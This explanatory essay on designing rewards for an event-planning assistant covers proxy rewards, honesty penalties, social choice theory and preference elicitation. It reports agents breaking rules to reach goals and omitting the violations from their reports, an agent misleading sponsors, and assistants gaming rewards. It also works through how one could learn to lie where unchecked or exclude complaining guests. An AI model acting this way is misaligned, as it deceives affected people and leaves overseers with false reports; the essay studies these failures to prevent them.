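Most people who signed up for the 2026 showcase in San Francisco did not come, so sign-ups are an unreliable stand-in for attendance, even though they arrive early and are easy to count. Sign-ups are also a means to attendance, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that rewarding means even slightly as if they were ends can lead to the worst possible outcome, a result Van Roy (2025) explains in *Reward Learning*.

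We can adapt the example to an assistant that runs events indefinitely. Suppose each event is worth 20 points but takes 100 days to prepare, and a day spent only on collecting sign-ups is really worth −1 because advertising costs money. If the written reward instead gives +1 for such a day, an assistant that only collects sign-ups and never holds an event earns 100 points every 100 days, while one that holds events earns about 20.

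Something like this happened in an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which Van Roy also describes. Researchers trained a reward function on people's choices between short clips of play. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The trained agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there, apparently because the learned function rewarded getting closer to the key as an end in itself.

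A single dinner is less vulnerable because nobody can collect more sign-ups after its date. Potential-based shaping also avoids the problem because it subtracts the credit for acceptances when the episode ends.

The gaps in the last two rows of the table are harder to close. If the judge reads only the assistant's own report, a better list of criteria won't help it detect a false promise the assistant made by phone. For delayed harm, a developer could withhold part of the reward for a month. But this would make training slower and credit assignment harder, and a simulator used in training would have to predict who falls ill and which suppliers complain.

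### Honesty towards sponsors

The agent that organised the Manchester meetup misled potential sponsors, and a reward based on our four concerns would not have penalised it for this. We could make honesty a component reward, make it a gate, or train it separately as a general disposition.

Suppose an honest dinner scores 0.70, and lying to a sponsor brings in enough money to raise the score to 0.80. The judge catches the lie with probability p. If honesty is a component worth 0.25, lying has an expected score of

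0.80 − 0.25p

so it pays unless the judge catches more than 40% of lies. If honesty is a gate and a detected lie reduces the whole score to zero, lying has an expected score of

0.80 × (1 − p)

and pays unless the judge catches more than 12.5%.

The case for scoring honesty as a component of the reward is that it can distinguish between degrees of dishonesty. "We expect about 40 guests" is a mild exaggeration if 35 have accepted, whereas inventing another sponsor is a serious lie. A component also does less damage when the judge wrongly detects a lie, and it still provides a training signal if every attempt in a group is somewhat dishonest. The case for making honesty a gate is that it deters more lies, and that better food for the guests doesn't compensate a sponsor for being deceived.

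Both methods reward lies that the judge misses, which is a serious weakness. If the assistant lies successfully in one attempt in a group and is honest in the others, the dishonest attempt gets the highest advantage. The assistant could therefore learn to lie only where nobody checks, such as on the phone.

The main argument for training honesty separately, on many tasks where the grader knows the truth, is that an assistant that is honest by habit might also be honest with florists and guests, and in situations no one thought to check. But the habit may not transfer from the training tasks to negotiations with sponsors, and later training on arranging dinners could weaken it if lying raises the score.

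It is probably best to train an honest disposition first, then add a gate for clear falsehoods that a judge can verify from the assistant's messages. A component reward seems least suitable for outright lies, because the assistant can offset the penalty for lying with reward from other components.

### How often agents put the goal first

Recent tests suggest that many agents will break a rule to achieve a goal. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gave 12 models tasks in which pressure to meet a performance target conflicted with ethical, legal or safety constraints. Violation rates ranged from 0% to 62.8%, and most models violated the constraints in at least a quarter of cases. Some later judged their own actions to be unethical.

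*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models in simulated workplaces. In each of 97 scenarios, the agent could fully complete its task only by breaking a rule. For example, a payment might need two signatures and have only one. Nobody was available to give permission, so the right response was to do part of the task and report back. The researchers varied where the rule appeared and whether the agent was pressured to finish, through instructions to see the task through and automatic messages whenever it stopped early.

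| Average share of runs that broke the rule | No pressure to finish | Pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| User stated the rule | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Rule was in an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents usually knew about the rules they broke. When agents under pressure broke a rule from a document, the rule had already appeared on their screen in 98.3% of cases. In a sample of these violations, 89% of the agents had written the rule down before breaking it. In the wider sample, the agents most often cited the user's goal as their justification. Their final reports often left out the violation, so a host who scored the work from such a report would have missed it.

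These figures don't measure how often agents break rules in ordinary work, because every scenario forced a choice between the rule and the goal. Also, the pressure came from instructions, not from training on a faulty reward. But the results are relevant to an assistant that has 40 guests to seat and finds that the restaurant's booking terms limit group size.

The models also differed. When the rule was in a document and they were under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. Capable agents therefore do not inevitably behave this way.

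### Can a capable model fill in the gaps?

A common reply is that modern models don't need a complete list. A model trained on thousands of accounts of parties and weddings has probably learned that a wheelchair user can't climb stairs, and it can infer the rest of what the host wants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield hoped for something similar in 2018, when they argued that AI systems would need to draw on the norms that fill the gaps in human contracts.

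In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated tasks on a phone. Each request had requirements that the user never stated but the agent could discover. For example, when a user with impaired vision asks for help setting up video calls, a good assistant also turns on larger text and voice guidance. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of tasks.

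That score is low partly because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed, so ordinary requests should be easier. The scoring was also strict, because a model had to meet every criterion to pass a task. If a typical task had four independent criteria, a model that met each one about 83% of the time would pass about 48% of tasks. The strongest current models are also newer than those tested. The results show that models often missed unstated requirements early in 2026, but we can't infer from them how often an assistant would forget the wheelchair user today.

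*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents and found that most never state the requirements they test, so models have to infer them.

A model can also identify a requirement and still fail to act on it, as the violations that Lee and colleagues recorded show. Training on an incomplete reward could make this failure more common. Suppose the model identifies access as important and spends 400 pounds on it in one attempt at the dinner, but spends nothing on it in another. The attempts score 0.89 and 1.00 on the listed concerns, so in a group of two, GRPO gives the first an advantage of −1 and the second +1. The model may address the missing concern at first, but training would teach it to stop.

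A developer could avoid this by using a capable model as the judge and asking it whether anything important went wrong, including things that aren't on the list. The judge could then penalise the upstairs room without a criterion for access, provided its input shows that one of the guests uses a wheelchair. This wouldn't help with phone calls that are missing from its input or illness that starts after it has given its score.

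## Success in whose eyes: hosts, guests and outsiders

A judge who checks whether anything important went wrong at the retirement dinner also needs to know whose complaints matter. The host is the assistant's *principal*, the person on whose behalf it acts. But the dinner also has many other *stakeholders*, people whose interests it affects, including the guests, the waiters and the neighbours. We could use the host's own preferences to weigh food against cost, but it isn't obvious that anyone's preferences should decide how to weigh Ann's satisfaction against Ben's.

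### Three meanings of "satisfactory"

A host who asks for "a success everyone finds satisfactory" could mean that everyone ranks the result first, that everyone finds it acceptable, or that everyone accepts how the group decided.

A group of 40 guests almost never shares a first choice. Even if each guest independently has a 90% chance of favouring the same restaurant, the chance that all 40 favour it is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. A longer list makes agreement rarer, because each guest has more possible favourites.

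If the dinner only has to be acceptable, a longer list of restaurants helps. Suppose each guest has a 98% chance of finding any given restaurant acceptable. The chance that all 40 will accept a particular restaurant is then 45%, and the chance that at least one of ten restaurants will suit everybody is over 99%. At 90% per guest, that last figure falls to 14%. These figures assume that objections are independent, but the guest with the nut allergy may object to most kitchens in town for the same reason. Guests may also become fussier if they learn that a single objection can rule a restaurant out. Plan B may well be nobody's favourite, but it is the most likely of our three plans to be acceptable to everyone, since the guest with the allergy would reject Plan A and the host would reject the bill for Plan C.

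If success means that the guests accept the procedure, the dinner doesn't have to please all of them. A guest who loses a fair vote can dislike the restaurant and still have no complaint about the decision. But the guests have to agree on a procedure first, and anyone who can see that a procedure will work against them has a reason to propose another. A fair vote also doesn't make the food safe.

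### Three guests, three venues and no winner

Suppose three guests rank the barn, the hotel and the hall as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | barn | hotel | hall |
| Ben | hotel | hall | barn |
| Cleo | hall | barn | hotel |

Suppose two of three people prefer a barn to a hotel, two prefer the hotel to a hall, and two prefer the hall to the barn. Whichever venue the assistant books, a majority would prefer a different one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

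If the assistant holds two votes in a row, their order determines the winner. When the guests first choose between the barn and the hotel, the barn wins and then loses to the hall. When they start with the hotel and the hall, the hotel wins and then loses to the barn. The venue added in the second vote always wins, so an assistant rewarded for low cost could get the cheapest venue chosen by saving it for that vote, even though every guest voted freely.

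Cycles are not especially common. If each guest picks one of the six possible rankings at random, a cycle occurs in 12 of the 216 cases, or about 6%.

### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps a better rule than majority voting would always produce a sensible group ranking. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no rule can, given some modest-looking conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five, which for our guests amount to the following:

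- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works whatever rankings the guests have.
- *Social ordering*: the result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if every guest prefers the barn to the hotel, the group ranking puts the barn above the hotel.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no one person whose preferences always prevail.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's order of the barn and the hotel depends only on how each guest orders those two, and not on where anyone places the hall.

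With more than two options, no rule satisfies all five conditions. Majority voting on pairs of options violates only social ordering. Always following the host's ranking violates only non-dictatorship, and many private dinners work that way without anyone objecting.

The theorem proves that no rule can cope with every possible set of rankings, but some decisions never produce the difficult sets, so groups can sometimes agree. Suppose the guests are choosing a start time of six, seven or eight o'clock, and each guest likes a time less the further it is from their ideal. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, majority voting then always gives a ranking, with the middle voter's favourite first. There is some evidence that discussion moves people's preferences towards this pattern. The pattern is less likely to hold for venues, which differ in food, distance and price.

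We can also avoid the impossibility by having the guests grade each venue from "terrible" to "excellent" and ranking the venues by their median grade. This rule satisfies versions of all five conditions, at least for an odd number of guests. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that the theorem had not covered this possibility. However, the guests must mean roughly the same thing by "good". If their standards might differ widely, a closely related impossibility result applies.

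Rankings may also give a reward function too little information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that relying on rankings is easier to justify in a vote than in a judgement about what would be best for people. The economist Amartya Sen argued that such judgements may require comparing how well off different people are. Scoring a finished dinner is closer to such a judgement than to a vote.

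### What the sum, the minimum and the product assume

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo rate two possible meals from 0 to 10.

| | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Sum | Minimum | Product | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasting menu | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| Buffet | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 216 | 6 |

The tasting menu scores higher by sum and median, while the buffet scores higher by minimum and product. The tasting menu would still have the higher median if the meal put Cleo in hospital and her score fell from 1 to 0.

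These rules make different assumptions about comparing people, which we can see by changing the numbers guests use to report the same feelings.

| | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings as above | tasting menu | buffet | buffet |
| Cleo rates out of 100, giving 10 and 60 | buffet | tasting menu | buffet |
| Everyone rates from 20 to 30 instead of 0 to 10 | tasting menu | buffet | tasting menu |

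Adding the guests' scores requires one point to represent the same amount of satisfaction for every guest. Taking the minimum requires a 6 to represent the same level of satisfaction for every guest, but the steps between scores can differ in size. Multiplying the scores gives the same answer whatever units Cleo uses, but zero must represent a meaningful baseline, such as an evening no better than staying at home.

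*Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) surveys which rules are possible under which assumptions. If we can't compare different people's well-being at all, no rule can both treat everyone alike and respect unanimous preferences, even if we know how strongly each person prefers one option to another on their own scale.

If we can compare both levels and gains, several rules are possible. Suppose that the rule treats everyone alike, that a gain for one person is always an improvement if it makes nobody else worse off, that the rule doesn't always favour inequality, and that people unaffected by a choice have no influence on it. For three or more people, only two kinds of rule then remain. One favours the option with the larger sum whenever the sums differ. The other is *leximin*, which compares the worst-off people and breaks ties by comparing the next worst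 off.

The product fails because its ranking can change when everyone's scale shifts by the same amount, as in the last row of the table. Someone who believes satisfaction has a natural zero would reject this objection.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that rational and impartial judgements have to add up people's utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, reconstruct the argument from two premises. The first is that each person's evaluations and our overall evaluation satisfy the four axioms of expected utility. The second is that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

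Let V(a, b) be the overall value of an evening that has utility a for Ann and b for Ben, and set V(0, 0) to zero. Now compare two coin tosses:

- *Together*: heads gives Ann a and Ben b, and tails gives both of them 0.
- *Apart*: heads gives Ann a and Ben 0, and tails gives Ann 0 and Ben b.

Either way, Ann has an even chance of a and an even chance of 0, so the tosses are equally good for her. The same is true of Ben. By the second premise, the tosses are equally good overall:

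½V(a, b) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b)

Since V(0, 0) is zero, V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b). When only Ann's evening can vary, the overall evaluation has to agree with hers about every gamble, which makes V(a, 0) a fixed multiple of a. The same reasoning applies to Ben, so

V(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b

The weights are equal if we also assume that swapping Ann's and Ben's levels of well-being makes no difference.

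The premises are plausible and the conclusion is surprisingly strong, but people have challenged both premises. The coin toss between two guests who want different restaurants was a challenge to the axioms. A critic of the second premise can point out that in the symmetrical case, "together" always leaves Ann and Ben equally well off, while "apart" always leaves one of them with nothing. Someone who cares about equality could prefer "together" even though neither Ann nor Ben does.

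Sen's objection accepts the premises and questions what the theorem adds up. Its utilities describe people's attitudes to risk, and they may not be proportional to well-being. Suppose the ratings in our example measure well-being, but utility is the square root of well-being. The totals are then

tasting menu: √10 + √10 + √1 ≈ 7.32

buffet: √6 + √6 + √6 ≈ 7.35

and the buffet wins. Harsanyi's theorem tells us to add utilities, but it doesn't tell us which meal to order until we know how utility relates to well-being.

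The theorem connects risk with inequality. Harsanyi also imagined an observer who has an equal chance of being any of the people affected. This observer would have a two-thirds chance of a 10 and a one-third chance of a 1 with the tasting menu, for an average of 7, and a certain 6 with the buffet. The tasting menu is better if it is right to be neutral about risks to well-being, but the buffet may be better if it is right to be cautious.

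*A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* defends Harsanyi by denying that "well-being" already has a precise quantitative meaning. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare it to the size of boxes. We may be able to tell which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice the size" could refer to length, area or volume. If amounts of well-being are similarly undefined, we can define them by people's attitudes to risk, and this closes the gap Sen identified. That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it doesn't help a designer who has only feedback forms, because a guest's ratings from 0 to 10 may not match that guest's attitudes to risk.

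In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) notes the further assumption that everyone uses the same probabilities. Suppose Ann and Ben both want the dinner in the garden, Ann because she expects sunshine and would enjoy it, and Ben because he expects rain and hopes it will end the speeches early. No single forecast makes the garden a good choice for both.

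### An assistant with several users

An assistant that answers to several people may not be able to compare the rewards they give it. Shelton (2000), in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, imagines a home entertainment system that chooses television programmes and that each resident rewards with a dial. A resident who gives rewards twice as large as everyone else's shouldn't get twice as much control.

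Shelton's solution gives every person the same total number of votes to spread across situations and actions. The agent chooses each action with a probability that depends on that action's share of the votes. The algorithm estimates which behaviour each person prefers, without comparing one person's rewards with another's, and votes on their behalf. It adjusts the votes until nobody could do better by changing only their own, which is a *Nash equilibrium*.

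In one test, an agent moved around a track with two loops that met in the middle. One person rewarded it for going round the left loop and another for going round the right. The agent learned to pick a direction at random in the middle and then complete that loop quickly. Adding the two rewards would have worked badly, because the agent would have earned as much by circling the left loop forever as by alternating, and would have had no reason to serve both people. Averaging the two people's ideal behaviour would have been worse, because the agent would have kept changing direction near the middle.

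In another test, the agent delivered cargo to three people. When one of them left, it adjusted its route without further training. An assistant for a family or a club could use this ability, because its users come and go.

Shelton writes that nobody could do better by lying about their rewards, but the equilibrium doesn't fully guarantee this. It means only that nobody can gain by changing their own votes while everyone else's stay the same. A false report would also cause the algorithm to change other people's votes.

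Equal votes would let the dinner guest with the nut allergy use nearly all of theirs on the menu and leave the music to others. But choosing at random in proportion to votes is fair only when every option is tolerable. It would be an acceptable way to pick a television programme, but if it were used for the menu, it could select a dish with almonds despite the allergic guest's votes.

### Users who value the future differently

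Even if we can compare people's rewards, adding them up can go wrong when some people are more patient than others. Pitis illustrates this with one person torn between work and play, but the same numbers fit a club with two members. Each month the club can hold a party or save towards a hall of its own. Dan gets 0.5 from a party now and values it half as much for every month he has to wait. Eve gets 0.3 from each month of saving and multiplies the value by 0.9 for every month of delay. An assistant that adds their values with equal weights gets these totals:

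| Plan | Dan's value plus Eve's |
|---|---|
| Party every month | 1.00 |
| Save every month | 3.00 |
| One party, then save | 3.20 |
| Two parties, then save | 3.18 |

The best plan is to hold one party and save from then on, so the assistant books a party. The next month it repeats the calculation, gets the same answer and books another. It never starts saving, and the club ends up with the worst plan in the table.

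Pitis proved that this problem is general. If people can discount the future at different rates, no combined preference that depends only on the current situation can meet four requirements at once: satisfying the axioms of expected utility, treating two plans as equal whenever everyone does, giving everyone some influence, and not reversing its plans as time passes. A reward that meets them has to depend on history, even if each person's own reward does not.

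Fortunately, the assistant doesn't have to remember everything that happened. It can multiply each person's weight by that person's discount factor after every step, which takes one extra number per person. After the first party, Dan's weight is 0.5 and Eve's is 0.9. Another party followed by saving is then worth

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 3.00) = 2.68

while saving at once is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. The assistant now starts saving, as it planned.

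The drawback of this consistency is that Dan's influence shrinks every month. After a year, Eve's weight is more than 1,000 times his, although he is still a member and would still enjoy a party. The plan made in the first month effectively binds everyone afterwards. Pitis proposes a compromise in which the assistant gradually replaces the old weights with the members' current ones. This gives up a little consistency so that the first month's plan doesn't determine decisions far in the future.

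Differences in patience should matter little for a retirement dinner, which takes only a few weeks to arrange, but they could matter a great deal for an assistant that manages a household's money or a club's events for years.

### The voting rule inside preference training

Developers often combine people's preferences without choosing a rule for it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The usual method assumes that one utility function u lies behind all the comparisons, and that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability

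e^u(a) ÷ (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Different raters want different things, however, and the reward model usually has no information about who made each comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information *hidden context*. They proved that training then ranks the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that a rater prefers it to another option.

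One hypothetical example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from families with high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for students from poorer families. Training the chatbot on all users' comparisons of its answers teaches it to mention the grant less. This slightly improves the advice for the majority but badly harms the students who need the money.

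The dinner has the same problem. Suppose 40 guests compare two menus, one with almonds and one without. For 39 of them, the almond menu is worth 7 and the other is worth 6. For the guest with the allergy, the almond menu is worth −100 and the other is worth 6. The almond menu has the lower average, 4.3 against 6, but it wins 97.5% of comparisons, so the reward model gives it the higher score.

The comparisons would look the same whether the fortieth guest was allergic to almonds or merely disliked them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Comparisons give the right ranking if disagreement between raters resembles random noise that affects every option in the same way, but an allergy affects only some dishes.

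Giving extreme preferences less weight can also be useful. If a rule fully counted how strongly each guest felt, one guest could dictate the menu by treating every dinner without oysters as a catastrophe. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Borda count is vulnerable to strategic voting. Suppose three guests rank four restaurants, with 4 points for first place and 1 for last. Two guests rank them B, A, C, D, and the third honestly ranks them A, B, C, D. Restaurant B wins by 11 points to 10. If the third guest falsely ranks B last, B drops to 9 points and A wins. Raters who train a reward model therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences. An organised group might have a large effect this way, although one rater among thousands could have little.

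Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a partial remedy. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one, so an answer that divides raters gets a wide range. They tested it on chatbot data in which raters had judged half of the pairs of answers by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The training data didn't show which pairs were which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. One version of the new model cut this to 13.4% by using the bottom of each answer's range as its score. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement on harmful answers depended on this cautious scoring, because the same model scored the harmful answer higher for 32.1% of the prompts without it.

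For the dinner, judging menus by the bottom 1% of the predicted range might catch the problem with the almonds, because one guest in 40 is 2.5% of the group. It would also give any other guest something close to a veto. A simpler improvement is to tell the reward model about the allergy, so that the context is no longer hidden.

### A band, a host and ten neighbours

Suppose the host is considering a band. The table gives each person's satisfaction from 0 to 10. For simplicity, we assume that everyone in a group feels the same and that we can compare one person's satisfaction with another's.

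| | Host | Each of 40 guests | Each of 10 neighbours | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band until 1 am | 10 | 8 | 1 | 340 | 1 |
| Band until 10 pm | 7 | 7 | 5 | 337 | 5 |
| No band | 6 | 6 | 9 | 336 | 6 |

An assistant that serves the host within limits would follow a rule such as "no music after 11 pm" and book the band until 10. One that weighs everyone equally would book it until 1 am. One that maximizes the lowest score would book no band. If everybody voted, the late band would win by 41 votes to 10.

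The case for serving the host is that the host pays, answers for the result and asked for the help. The host's rating is also much easier to get than ratings from 51 people. But outsiders are then protected only by the limits somebody thought to write down, and the assistant has no reason to do more than those limits require. For example, if music must stop by 11 p.m. and the host would enjoy it until then, the assistant will schedule music right up to the limit, even though the neighbours will hear it.

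A reward that weighs everyone's interests protects the neighbours without a rule about music, because their annoyance lowers the total. It also accounts for how many people are affected and how much. But it requires comparisons between people, which are hard to make and which people can easily distort by exaggerating. It also allows many small pleasures to outweigh one person's misery. And it may be too impartial for a private party, since most hosts would give extra weight to the person who is retiring, and few people would object.

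A guaranteed minimum for everyone prevents the misery. If the minimum is 5, the late band is ruled out and the host can choose between the other two options. This works well when the minimum covers specific needs, such as safe food, a way into the building and a night's sleep. If it depends on people's own ratings, a guest who gives every party a 3 could block all of them.

Letting the group decide avoids having to compare people's satisfaction, and people may accept a result they helped choose. It suits questions in which everyone has a similar stake, such as the date. But a majority can vote for the almonds, and an assistant can't poll 40 people about every detail.

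For a private dinner, serving the host seems the best default, as long as everyone the dinner could seriously harm has a guaranteed minimum. A club whose members share the cost would have a stronger case for voting or counting all members equally.

All four answers require somebody to decide who counts. If we leave out the neighbours, the late band easily has the best total and the best minimum. If we include an eleventh household, the totals become 341, 342 and 345, and having no band becomes the best option. The decision therefore depends on how far down the street we go. For a guaranteed minimum, we can draw the boundary generously, because adding a household that hears nothing doesn't affect the result. The boundary matters more for a vote, because people with little at stake can outvote those with a lot.

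### Guests who stay away or don't reply

Guest surveys usually leave out people who didn't attend, without anyone deciding to exclude them. Suppose 40 people are invited to a dinner. If it is held on the ground floor, all 40 come and give it an average rating of 7. If it is held upstairs, the food is better, but four guests can't manage the stairs and stay at home, and the other 36 give it an average of 7.4. The upstairs dinner scores higher when only the ratings of those who came are averaged.

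Counting the four absent guests as zeros lowers its average to 6.7. The ground floor is better as long as the absent guests' satisfaction averages less than 3.4. Giving them zeros would be unfair to the assistant if they were on holiday, so the score should depend on why they stayed away.

An assistant trained on the average rating given by attendees could learn to raise its reward by sending late invitations to people who tend to complain, or by choosing venues they find hard to reach. Dividing the total of the ratings by the number of people the host wanted to invite, instead of the number who came, removes most of this incentive.

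Some guests won't fill in the survey. If 12 of the 36 reply and give an average score of 8.5, the average for all 36 could be anywhere from 2.8 (if the rest would all have given 0) to 9.5 (if they would all have given 10). Neither extreme is likely, but guests who had a dull evening may be less inclined to reply, and so may those who were too polite to criticise the host. Phoning six of the guests who didn't reply, chosen at random, would probably reveal more than several more voluntary replies. Somebody other than the assistant should choose whom to phone.

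Guest surveys don't reach the neighbours, or the sponsors whom the agent in Manchester misled. A designer who wants their experience to affect the score has to ask them separately or check the assistant's messages to them.

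## Getting the specification from people instead of writing it once

After a host decides whose interests count, somebody still has to turn the host's wishes into a reward. So far we have mostly assumed that a designer does this once, before training. Designers can also get the specification from people gradually, through rough drafts, examples, answers to questions or reactions to what the assistant does. The best method depends partly on what people can state.

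### What people without AI training can write down

In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested whether people find it easier to specify a goal or a reward. They recruited 30 people online, 21 of whom had never taken a course on AI. Half of them watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car collecting a passenger and charging its battery. They then specified each behaviour as a goal, by listing the facts that should be true at the end. They also specified it as a reward, by filling in a table of scores, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase.

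Only 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the rewards. The most common mistake was to include a fact that was true only partway through the task. For example, people listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot had put it down by the end of the video. A host might list "three restaurants are holding a table for us" as a requirement, when it is only a step towards booking one of them.

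Rewards aren't necessarily easier to write than goals. In the main study, people took 81% longer to write rewards than goals, and most said goals were easier. When five new participants saw videos that highlighted facts becoming false, they got 73% of the goals and 67% of the rewards right.

The other half of the participants did the reverse task. They read a goal or a reward and chose which of three videos it would produce, and they were right more than 90% of the time with both goals and rewards. This test was easier, since a guess had a one-in-three chance of being right, but the result suggests that people may be better at checking a specification than at writing one. If so, it makes sense for a machine to write the first draft and for the host to correct it.

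These tasks were small, with six or seven facts and no randomness. Participants also described behaviour they had just watched, whereas a host planning a dinner has no such example to watch.

There are several ways to ask people for less than a complete reward:

| Method | What the person supplies | What the method infers |
|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-conquer design | a reward for each of several situations | one reward for all situations |
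| Inverse reward design | one reward, and the situations its author had in mind | what the author may have meant |
| Learned reward model | choices between options | a score for any option |
| Generated rubric | only the request | criteria for success |
| Assistance game | ordinary behaviour, corrections and answers | the goal, while the task is under way |

### One situation at a time

Designers normally look for a single reward that works in every situation they can think of, but a change that fixes one situation often breaks another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each situation instead. The method assumes that each reward leads to good behaviour in its own situation, and looks for a common reward that would explain all of them.

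For the dinner, the host might first consider two restaurants that differ only in food and cost. One scores 0.3 higher on food and the other 0.2 higher on cost, and the host writes a reward that selects the better food. In a second situation, one restaurant scores 0.1 higher on cost and the other 0.3 higher on venue, and the host's reward selects the cheaper one. If the host made no mistakes, then

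0.3 × food weight > 0.2 × cost weight

0.1 × cost weight > 0.3 × venue weight

Together these imply that the food weight is more than twice the venue weight, although the host never compared the two. The actual method allows for mistakes, so it treats such weights as more probable, not certain.

Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people who set rewards for crossing a grid of different terrains and 60 who set them for a robot arm moving near a person and a vase. On average, writing separate rewards took 51% less time than writing a joint one. In new situations, the gap between the resulting behaviour and the best possible behaviour was 70% smaller.

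The advantage of separate rewards depended on how many of the five terrain types each grid contained. Separate rewards helped most when each grid had three or four. They made little difference with only two, because the trade-offs were trivial, or with all five, because each grid was then as hard as the whole problem. A host should therefore probably consider situations that each involve some of the concerns but not all of them. As in the previous study, though, participants were copying behaviour that the researchers showed them.

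### Treating a written reward as evidence

Ratner and colleagues built on a method for interpreting a single reward, introduced in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). In that paper's example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that will cross lawns and dirt paths. The reward doesn't account for lava because the engineer never expected any, so a robot that takes it literally might drive into lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that the robot should instead treat the reward as evidence of what the engineer wanted, and interpret it in light of the situations the engineer had in mind.

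They assume that a designer usually writes rewards that work well in those situations. The probability of writing a particular reward is proportional to

e^(β × true value of the behaviour it produces there)

where a higher β means a more skilful designer.

Suppose our host writes a reward for food, venue and cost that doesn't mention noise. The host may want quiet for the speeches, or may prefer a lively party. The assistant thinks there is a 30% chance that the host needs quiet, and has found two restaurants with these true values:

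| | Host needs quiet | Host doesn't mind noise |
|---|---|---|
| Loud grill | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Quiet restaurant | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Suppose the host could have written only two rewards, one that penalises noise and one that doesn't. If the host was thinking only of quiet restaurants, both rewards would have led to the same dinner. The assistant then learns nothing from the omission, and the probability that the host needs quiet stays at 30%.

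But if the host had these two restaurants in mind, the reward without a penalty would select the grill. With β = 5, a host who needs quiet would write that reward with probability

e^0.5 ÷ (e^0.5 + e^3.5) ≈ 0.05

while a host who doesn't mind noise would write it with probability 0.73. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the host needs quiet falls from 30% to about 3%. The same written reward therefore justifies different conclusions, depending on what its author was considering.

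Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then had the robot choose the plan with the best worst-case result across the plausible rewards. In the dinner example, this rule would choose the quiet restaurant in the first case. In their simulations, the robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when the designer had given it no way to identify lava.

This caution also rules out good surprises. The robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava, and the assistant might turn down a museum that offered its hall for free. The method also fails if the true reward isn't among the candidates, so it wouldn't help an assistant that never considered noise. And a real host rarely tells the assistant which restaurants they had in mind.

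### Learning a reward from choices

A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of options, so the host doesn't have to write any numbers. But it can hide disagreements between those people, as it did with the almond menu.

A learned model also has no written list of criteria. If it gives the grill a high score, the host can't tell whether the score accounts for the noise or the training data included no loud restaurants, in which case the score is little more than a guess.

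The timing of people's judgements also matters. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, distinguish an expert who judges a cake recipe in advance from a person who reports whether the cake tasted good. They argue that an agent trained only on advance judgements can't discover good ideas that the experts don't appreciate. Guests' reports after the meal would be better evidence about the food than a host's opinion of the menu, but they would arrive too late to improve that dinner.

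### A new rubric for every request

In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a weighted rubric for each request before training. A second model writes small programs to check exact requirements, such as a word limit. The reward combines the rubric score, the results of these checks and a judge model's separate rating of the whole answer.

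For the retirement dinner, the host would supply only the original request. The model might add the requirements that the kitchen confirm its allergy procedure and that everyone be able to hear the speeches, while a program would check that the bills total no more than 2,000 pounds.

Weng and colleagues compared this reward with an existing learned reward model by using each to train the same small language model. Its average score on three tests of writing and following instructions was 40.3 before training. It rose to 44.2 with the learned reward model, 47.2 with rubrics alone and 49.9 with the full method. Explicit criteria may not explain the whole difference, because the judge that applied the rubrics was a larger and newer model than the learned reward model.

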